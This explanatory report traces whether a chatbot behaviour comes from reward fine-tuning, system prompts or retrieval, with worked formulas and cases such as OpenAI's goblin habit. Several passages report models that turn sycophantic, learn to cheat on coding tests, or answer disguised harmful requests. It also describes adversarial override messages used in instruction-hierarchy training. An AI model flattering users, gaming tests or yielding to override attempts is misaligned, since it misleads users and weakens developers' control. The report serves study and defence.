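# How reward training, system prompts and retrieval shape a chatbot's behaviour, and how to tell which one is responsible

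## What sets a chatbot's behaviour, and what an outsider can see

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are mathematical functions that a company has fitted to text. When a chatbot starts to flatter its users, or refuses to answer a question it answered last week, the cause may lie in the model itself, in instructions the company has put ahead of the conversation, or in a web page the system has just looked up. The reply can be identical in each case, but the fix and who can make it depend on the cause.

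### From fixed weights to an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, which the developer sets through training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reward-based fine-tuning, the developer scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After training, nothing a user types changes the weights, though the company may use saved conversations to train a later model.

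Suppose the text so far ends with "The capital of Australia is". The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.92, "Sydney" 0.05, and all other tokens the remaining 0.03 between them (these figures are invented). Ordinary software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks that token.

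Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the individual samples drawn from it. A single strange reply from a chatbot may be an unlucky draw, so an investigator needs to explain how often such a reply occurs.

A model's context is all the text it takes in before it produces the next token. In a commercial product, the user's message is often a small part of the context. The system prompt comes before the message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked prompts, describes it as the standing layer of instructions that fixes an assistant's identity, tools, format and refusals. The context may also include the earlier conversation, notes about the user, and documents fetched for the current request. Fetching documents this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short.

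Text in the context can pass for something the model learned in training. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated 9 November, includes a paragraph about the suspension of two other Claude models that June and states that Claude knows of these events only from this notice. A user who asks about the suspension can get a correct answer without a web search, even though the model's weights contain nothing about it.

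### The deployment as one distribution

A deployment is a model together with everything the product wraps around it. Its behaviour fits in one expression:

**p(answer | system prompt, retrieved text, conversation and memory, user message; weights)**

This stands for the probability of each possible answer, given the four kinds of text to the right of the bar and the weights after the semicolon. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the token probabilities along the way. With *c* for the full context, *θ* for the weights and *y₁, y₂, …* for the tokens of the answer:

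p(y | c; θ) = p(y₁ | c; θ) × p(y₂ | c, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Each token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a small influence on the choice of the first word can change the rest of the answer.

Reward-based fine-tuning changes *θ*, while the system prompt and retrieval change only *c*. In the Australian example, the probability of "Sydney" could rise from 0.05 to 0.60 because of a training run whose scorers kept preferring "Sydney", a system prompt for a quiz game that calls for wrong answers, or a retrieved page that contains the error. A user who gets "Sydney" can't tell from the answer which of these caused it.

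*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) describes a system, as seen by someone who can only send queries, as a collection of response distributions, one for each possible query. Two systems differ only if their distributions differ for at least one query. An outsider can therefore estimate the left-hand side of the expression, one query at a time, and must infer the terms on the right. A single query rarely identifies the cause, but a set of well-chosen queries may, because a bad web page and a bad reward will seldom distort the same range of answers.

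The terms also affect one another. The retrieved text depends on the user's message, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product may also use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to write a better search query. Two people can therefore type the same question and get answers based on different pages.

### How the three mechanisms compare

| | Reward-based fine-tuning | System prompt | Retrieval |
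|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The model's developer, or anyone with the hardware if the weights are public | The provider, or the developer of an app built on the model | The provider, who picks the sources, and whoever writes the pages |
| Speed and cost | A training run, then testing and a staged release | An edit to a text file, plus whatever testing the provider chooses | An edit to a page or a document store, effective once the system picks it up |
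| Whom it reaches | Everyone whose question goes to those weights | Everyone using that product or persona | People whose question triggers a lookup that returns that text |
| How to undo it | Restore older weights or train again | Delete the line | Remove the text or switch the lookup off |

An example of this difference in speed came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that turned out to be sycophantic (prone to flattery and agreement). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release finished on a Friday, that the company edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, and that on Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours.

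Even that was fast for a change of weights, because the old version was still available. Removing one habit while keeping the rest of what a model has learned takes more training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the company traced a habit of using goblin metaphors to a reward signal, but only after it had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5. So it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, instead.

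An easy edit to a system prompt can still make a chatbot perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, capping the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it.

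Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* states that updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the developer interface. New weights affect both products if both run on them. Retrieval affects the fewest conversations, but it can change the answers in those conversations a lot. Lin cites a test on a question set called FreshQA in which retrieval raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0%.

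### Four other components that can look like these

Memory is information about a user that the product stores outside the model and inserts into later conversations. It is part of the context in the expression above. An outsider can mistake its effects for a change in the model because it builds up without any action by the provider.

An output filter is separate software that checks a finished or half-finished answer and blocks or replaces it. To the user, the result looks much like a refusal the model learned in training. A product may well have both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists protections trained into GPT-5.6 alongside real-time checks. Other checks change the model's context instead. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 mentions reminders that the company may send to the model when triggered by a classifier, a program that sorts messages by type.

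Routing sends different messages to different models, so the weights behind a product can change while its name stays the same. According to an Anthropic announcement quoted in the Opus 5 prompt, Opus 5 answers some queries sent to the stronger Claude Fable 5, in under 5% of sessions on average. ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

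The reasoning effort setting controls how much intermediate text a model generates before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models lists values from "none" to "max", with defaults that vary by model. The intermediate text takes up room in the context, but the developer interface does not display it.

Three such causes, none of which changed the model's weights, affected Claude Code users in the spring of 2026. A lower default for reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from the context lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and the cap on reply length lasted from 16 to 20 April. Each affected a different share of the traffic, and from outside they looked like one broad decline in the model.

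### What "responsible" means

A component is responsible for a behaviour if replacing that component, while keeping everything else the same, would make the behaviour disappear or weaken. Lin proposes a counterfactual test of this kind for fine-tuning, which checks which behaviours change when fine-tuning is applied or removed while external filters stay fixed. Engineers call the practical version ablation. Anthropic's engineers used it to find the harmful line in Claude Code's prompt by deleting lines and measuring the effect of each.

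Whether a component counts as responsible for a behaviour depends on what replaces it in the test. Swapping today's system prompt for last week's shows whether the changes between them affected the behaviour, while deleting the prompt shows the effect of having it at all. Choosing a replacement for the weights is harder because no model exists without them, so the comparison has to be with an earlier version or with the model before fine-tuning.

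More than one component can be responsible under this definition. Suppose a behaviour appears in 30 replies out of 100, and restoring either the old prompt or the old weights reduces that to 5. Each component then accounts for 25 of the 30, so the two shares add up to more than the whole, and we can't say what percentage was due to the prompt. The goblins were roughly such a case. They clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI found that the reward meant to train that personality favoured creature words.

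The test can also err in the opposite direction when two components each cause the same behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, avoids topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has written that the refusals disappeared when people ran the weights on their own machines, and attributed them to a filter. Lin says the censorship is partly in the weights and partly in the official app's filters. Lin's account fits the evidence better, because independent groups retrained or edited the weights to remove the refusals, which would have been pointless if the model answered freely without the filter. When a trained refusal and a filter both block the same question, removing only one still leaves the user without an answer. Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that neither is responsible, and their effect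 shows only when both are removed together.

### What an outsider can reach

An outsider's access determines which of these replacements they can make. Access is usually labelled black-box, grey-box or white-box, but writers disagree about what grey-box means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as its token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and retrieval stores, but not the weights. Naming what the outsider has access to is clearer than using the label.

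In a chat product, an outsider can change the message, the account and any settings the provider exposes, which may include web search, memory, the choice of model and the thinking level. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an unpersonalised option that leaves out memories and custom instructions, apart from rare safety uses. The outsider can't change the system prompt, the filters or the routing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that silent updates by the provider break reproducibility, so the product may have changed between a test on Monday and one on Friday.

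**The developer interface**, often called the API, lets a programmer send text to a model without the chat product's own prompt. The programmer can write a system prompt or omit it, supply chosen documents in place of a live search, and set the reasoning effort. This gives control over most of the context, so it is the most useful access outsiders commonly get for studying context effects.

A chat product can differ from the provider's API in more than its system prompt. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two on eight behaviours and found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat product than through the API. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat product behaved worse than the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) matched seven chat systems to their nearest API models and noted that providers do not generally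 reveal which exact version of a model produced a given chat response. A gap between product and API may therefore come from the prompt, a filter, a setting or different weights. The provider is better placed to identify the cause. Anthropic, for example, reported that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt.

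**Word probabilities.** Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest next tokens. These give an outsider a much finer measurement, though nothing new to vary. Telling a probability of 30% from one of 33% takes several thousand sampled replies from each version, whereas log probabilities show the figure directly, with some noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to watch for changes in a service, including fine-tuning, an edited system prompt and a different set of graphics chips. Because any of these can shift the log probabilities, a shift is good evidence of a change but does little to identify which one occurred.

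**Downloadable weights.** An outsider who has the weights can vary everything in the expression, including *θ*, by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version or by training it further. The download does not include the provider's system prompt, filters or live search, so it cannot on its own explain what the official app does. The models most people ask about are also not available this way. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that the most powerful models run on their providers' own machines and that outsiders can only query them.

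Published system prompts, release notes and incident reports don't amount to an experiment on their own, but they give outsiders details they would otherwise have to guess. For example, an outsider can send the same question through the API with and without a published system prompt, which is as close as most outsiders can get to testing the product without its prompt. However, the published prompt may differ from the one used in the chat being studied. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off, and keeps the other versions private. Developers publish training data and internal test results even less often, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers still decide whether to give third parties in-depth access.

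## How reward-based fine-tuning changes a model, and the traces it leaves

If answers with metaphors tend to score slightly higher during reward-based fine-tuning, training makes them more common, even if nobody wanted that or wrote an instruction to use more metaphors. A short formula gives the size of the change, and most of the traces an outside observer can look for follow from that formula.

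### From example answers to a reward

After pretraining, the developer first fine-tunes the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 Think, part of a family of models with public weights and training data, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. Its later stages were much smaller, with about 200,000 pairs of compared answers and then 105,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

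People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so the next step is to collect comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. OpenAI used this sequence in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and much of today's practice is based on it.

The developer then fits a reward model, a separate network that takes in a context *c* and an answer *y* and returns a number, *r(c, y)*. The usual way to connect these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

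**P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(c, y) − r(c, y′))))**

Two answers with the same reward each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the model learns raters' preferences whether or not they ought to have them. If raters lean towards answers that flatter the person asking, flattery earns a higher reward.

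### Optimising against the reward

Next the developer trains the chatbot's own model. In one common method, software samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that answers above the group's average become likelier and those below it less likely. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, so a model that chases its scores too far can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. To limit this, developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

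**maximise E[r(c, y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)**

Here *p₀* is the starting model's distribution over answers, *p* is the new one, and *E* is the average over the new model's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y | c) / p₀(y | c)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of drift. (Some papers put 1/β in its place, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

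This problem has an exact solution:

**p(y | c) = p₀(y | c) × exp(r(c, y) / β) / Z(c)**

*Z(c)* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side *p\**, we can check the solution by rearranging the objective into β log Z(c) − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on *p*, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when *p* equals *p\**.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers have a certain style, and the style adds 1 to the reward. The odds of an answer having the style start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the style's share rises to about 7%. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is about 55 and the share rises to about 36%. At β = 0.1, nearly every answer has the style.

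A much weaker preference can have the same effect. If raters prefer the style only 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. At β = 0.1, this gap again multiplies the odds by about 7.4, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. A preference too weak for a developer to notice while reading the comparisons can therefore become a visible habit.

Real training only approximates this formula. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it as an idealisation that ordinary algorithms approach when they run nearly to convergence. Olmo 3's last training stage has no drift penalty, so the formula would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but training stops after a limited number of steps, well short of that point.

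### Other sources of the score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) doesn't use a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express an answer's reward as β × log(p(y | c) / p₀(y | c)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so the developer can train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The target is the same as with a separate reward model, so an outsider has little reason to expect a different kind of trace.

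AI feedback replaces the human raters with a language model that judges the answers, often against written principles. It costs less, but the judge's leanings affect the reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small part of the reward can pass a judge's trait to the trained model. Two judges with different traits scored every answer, and the researchers split the reward into the judges' average and the difference between them. The difference made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but when the researchers removed it, the trait no longer passed to the trained model in either of the two cases they tried. A developer reading a sample of such scores would probably notice nothing odd.

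With verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. This takes human taste out of the score, though a badly written check can still reward cheating. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared such checks with reward models under a single training recipe. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on checked mathematics did. Gains on open-ended tasks needed a reward model, and they levelled off when a program did the scoring, whatever the prompts were. The comparison measured quality rather than verbal habits, but it gives some reason to suspect a reward model before a mathematics checker when a chatbot's conversational manner changes.

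### A change in rates that outlasts the prompt

Training changes the weights, so its effects remain when the text around the user's message changes. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether this was true of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's answers. They made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 32% on the harder tasks, but the answers stayed as uniform as before.

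Instructions can also fail to reverse behaviour learned from rewards. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded them for breaking one. Putting the rules back at the start of the conversation, as developer instructions, left violations far above their level before the reward training.

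An outside observer can test for this persistence by changing or removing the prompt, where the product allows it. If the behaviour remains, the prompt was not necessary for it. This suggests that the behaviour comes from the weights, but it doesn't show that reward training is responsible, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also shape the weights.

The formula also implies that the trace will be a change in how often the model says something. It multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so it can make a rare turn of phrase common but cannot produce an answer whose starting probability was zero. A habit learned this way appears in some replies and not others, and its wording varies. A chatbot that repeats the same unusual sentence word for word is more likely to be copying from its context.

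Small tests can easily miss a change in how often a model does something. Suppose a word appears in 1% of replies and training raises that to 2.75%. Someone who then collects ten replies has a 76% chance of never seeing the word. It takes 108 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and far more to show that the rate has gone up.

Timing is another clue, because a trained habit should appear suddenly when the provider switches to a new version, as GPT-4o's flattery did in April 2025. It should also appear in every product that runs on those weights. But timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because providers often rewrite prompts and change settings on the day they launch a model.

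### Spread beyond the rewarded situation

The formula treats each context separately. If the developer rewards a style only in answers to physics questions, the ideal solution leaves answers about cooking unchanged. A real model uses the same weights for both subjects, so an adjustment that raises the style's probability in physics answers will usually change it in other answers too. The formula does not predict by how much, and experiments give very different results.

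Khursheed and colleagues found a narrow effect. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering requests it should refuse, but only when the request came in one disguise. In 60 training steps, the share of disguised requests it answered rose from 8% to 82%. The share rose somewhat for a second, related disguise and hardly at all for plain requests. But every request also appeared in plain form during training, and they penalised the model for answering that version, so it had direct evidence of where the behaviour should stop.

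Their other experiment had no such boundary. They trained the same model in coding environments that rewarded cheating on the tests. Its rate of cheating then rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, but rose only slightly on a second such set and on short writing tasks with an exploitable marking scheme.

A developer may also want the effects of reward training to spread beyond the training tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

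Training a model on one behaviour can bring out a different one. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about invented characters. One of these, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models showed neither behaviour. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to teach only the duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It never appeared when the researchers taught the same style to a model that had not been trained on the documents. When they taught a different style to a model that had been trained on them, it appeared in at most 10% of replies.

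This experiment used imitation rather than reward, but it suggests that an unwanted habit may never have been rewarded itself and may have come with something the developer did reward. Even when one behaviour brings another with it, a prompt may be the trigger. When Hahm and colleagues used only a line in the system prompt to tell the document-trained models to adopt the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of replies, because the link between the two was already in the weights.

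### Less variety and more agreement

The formula predicts some loss of variety, since exponential weighting concentrates probability on whatever scores highest. Earlier studies attributed the sameness of chatbot prose to reward training. Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 of these models, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. Instruct is a second version of the model, which answers without writing out its reasoning.

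| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards from automatic checks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

In Think, imitating two teacher models caused the whole net loss of variety. In Instruct, the two stages that train on preferences or rewards accounted for 28 of the 66 points lost. Models that went straight from pretraining to automatic rewards kept 93% of their variety. Uniform answers are therefore evidence of fine-tuning, but only weak evidence of reward training. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, the reward stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety in Instruct.

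Judging variety by wording alone can make a loss look like a gain. When the Think model wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Agreeableness is more closely connected to reward. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, and the agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several replies from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. Taking more samples produced more agreement on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and more correction on the rest.

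In their mathematics, the change that training causes in a behaviour with starting probability *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half and close to zero near either end. An observer could therefore expect a reward for agreement to have the most effect on questions where the starting model's answers are mixed, and little effect where it already gives the factual answer almost every time. In the earlier example, with a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.5, a reply that starts at 50% rises to 88%, while one that starts at 0.1% stays under 1%.

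A new reward, new example answers or a new system prompt can each make a chatbot more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to give five models a warmer tone. Wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. A system prompt asking two of the models for the same warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, though it still raised wrong answers by as much as 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

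### OpenAI's goblins

The fullest public account of a reward producing an unintended habit concerns the word "goblin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. One use of the word in an answer was harmless, and the increases did not seem alarming.

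The creatures appeared much more often with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

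The habit had been growing from one model version to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was responsible. The prompt alone could still have explained the evidence up to this point, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins. The company used Codex to compare answers from reward training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage measures the consistency of the preference, not its size, which by the arithmetic above need not have been large.

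The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked creature words during training with and without the prompt, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The absolute increases could still have differed greatly. If a word had started in 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of the others (invented figures), a doubling would have brought it to 8% and 0.1%, and users of the default personality would hardly have noticed. One would expect similar relative growth if training had multiplied the odds of creature words by a similar factor everywhere, instead of teaching the model to use them only with the Nerdy prompt.

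The habit also reached later models through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples, so the next model can learn to imitate a tic that a reward has made common. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

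OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often as soon as the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from the changes to the reward and data. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

OpenAI put its instruction against goblins in the Codex prompt, which it had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub with the rest of the tool. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the prompt forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, so anyone with the tool can compare its behaviour with and without them.

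The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether it would still mention goblins so often. The drop after March shows that the Nerdy prompt was responsible for many of the mentions in GPT-5.4. The increase in GPT-5.5, which had no such prompt, shows that the weights could sustain the habit without it. OpenAI's evidence does not settle how much of that increase came from rewards and how much from imitating earlier mentions of goblins.

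### What outsiders could have worked out

Outsiders discovered the Codex line in late April 2026, shortly before OpenAI explained it, and their guesses are a fair test of what can be inferred from the traces. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a 28 April post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Mollick reasoned that system prompts are usually kept as short as possible, so the model would presumably talk about goblins a lot without the line. His inference was sound, because an instruction to stop doing something odd is evidence that the odd behaviour comes from somewhere other than the instruction.

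Better evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Arena's announcement of a chart showing how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin" and similar words in Arena's traffic. Arena confirmed the habit and said that it had no instruction against gremlins in its own setup. The habit therefore existed outside OpenAI's own products and varied with the model version, which suggests that it came from the weights.

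The post then describes tests run through the developer interface, which led its author to the opposite conclusion. Each test took ten replies from each of five models, with and without the Codex prompt. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word that starts with *g* and ends with *n*, it never chose "goblin", though GPT-5.2 chose it eight times out of ten. An invitation to talk about fantasy and adventure produced almost no mentions of goblins from any model. The author took these results as evidence against a training artefact and leaned slightly towards explaining the goblins as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

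Ten replies are too few to catch a word that appears in a few per cent of answers. The questions also called for one-word replies, which left no room for metaphors, and the habit was a way of making metaphors. The Codex prompt affected the results as well. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it.

Sending a few hundred requests for ordinary explanations, once under the Nerdy personality and once under the default, would probably have revealed the concentration that OpenAI found in its traffic. Repeating the requests on successive models with the same prompt text could have shown that the weights had changed. Neither test would have shown whether the reward was responsible. One guess in the LessWrong post came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that a couple of human raters had liked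 goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Andy Ayrey, another commenter, suspected heavy reward training on code, where engineers talk about cursed behaviour. Alexander came close, but either explanation would have produced the same rising chart. To tell them apart, OpenAI needed the scores its reward signals had given to matched answers, samples taken during training, and the fine-tuning data.

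## How system prompts steer a model, and the traces they leave

As a stopgap against goblins, OpenAI added a line to the Codex prompt. A line like that affects the model's behaviour because software sends it with every request and training has taught the model to follow text in the system prompt.

### From template to context

Providers usually keep a system prompt as a template with blanks and conditional passages, which software completes for each request. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the template for Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The template includes a sentence about searching the web unless search is off. It includes a passage about memory only if the user has that feature, with directions to "tap" an icon on a phone or "click" it on a computer. Two people who ask the same product the same question can therefore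 have slightly different system prompts. The differences can be much larger between products, and SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself on GitHub, lists prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot that answers posts on X.

The software then joins the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, with the system prompt first. Special markers, which users can't normally type, show where each piece begins and whether it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier turns. The last marker opens the model's turn, and the model starts to answer.

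The model chooses each token using an operation called attention, which compares the current position with every earlier one and draws most heavily on the best matches. Those earlier positions include the system prompt throughout the reply. Software usually stores the intermediate results for the prompt to save time, but the model still draws on them at every step. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to supply the system prompt again with the user's next message. If it fills in the template afresh each time, an edit to the system prompt can affect a conversation already under way.

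### Why the model follows it

A system prompt would influence even a model that has only been pretrained, since a text that opens by describing a courteous assistant tends to continue courteously. But such a model would have no particular tendency to follow the prompt over a user who contradicts it. Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by their source, and called this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order OpenAI now uses: system messages first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's, and last the output of tools such as web search.

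They also state the rule as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the replies that each role's instructions allow, from the system downwards. For each role in turn:

**Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁**

If the system prompt requires French and the user wants fewer than 50 words, a short French reply satisfies both. If the user wants English, no reply can satisfy both, and the procedure drops the user's request. Applied literally, the procedure would also drop a request for brevity in the same message, though the training is meant to keep whatever is compatible.

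OpenAI trains this procedure into the model's weights with the kind of reward described in the previous section, and no software enforces it when the chatbot answers. Each training task has a fixed rule from a higher role, such as never revealing a PIN, and a small program that checks the reply. A second model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training and revises it to make that model more likely to break the rule. The model in training earns a reward if its reply still obeys the rule. In GPT-5-Mini, this training raised average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the model's share of wins in chat comparisons against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. Other training recipes use supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026).

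Telling a model in the prompt which source to put first is a poor substitute for training it to do so. *IHEval* (2025) tested adding a paragraph of such instructions and found no noticeable improvement. How strongly a prompt steers a model therefore depends partly on the model's weights, and a provider can change the effect of a line in the prompt by releasing a new model, without editing the line.

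### How reliably models obey

In early 2025, models often failed to follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicted it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pairs of contradictory rules that a program could check, such as writing at least ten sentences or fewer than five. Given only one rule, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the system prompt gave one rule and the user's message gave its opposite, the worst model followed the system prompt 9.6% of the time on average, and the best 45.8%. The models seldom mentioned the contradiction, and the one that did so most often mentioned it in about a fifth of its replies.

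Newer models do much better on a different set of conflicts. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that on average they followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when the user's request conflicted with it. They followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time, but followed rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. A provider who wants to tilt a chatbot's opinions is therefore using the kind of instruction that current models follow best. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on the same requests.

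Prompts from real products are longer and messier than these. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) presents a test with 14 system prompts based on published prompts for custom chatbots, and 239 handwritten requests that either fit the prompt or conflict with it. GPT-5-Mini scored 82% on it before OpenAI's extra training and 89% after.

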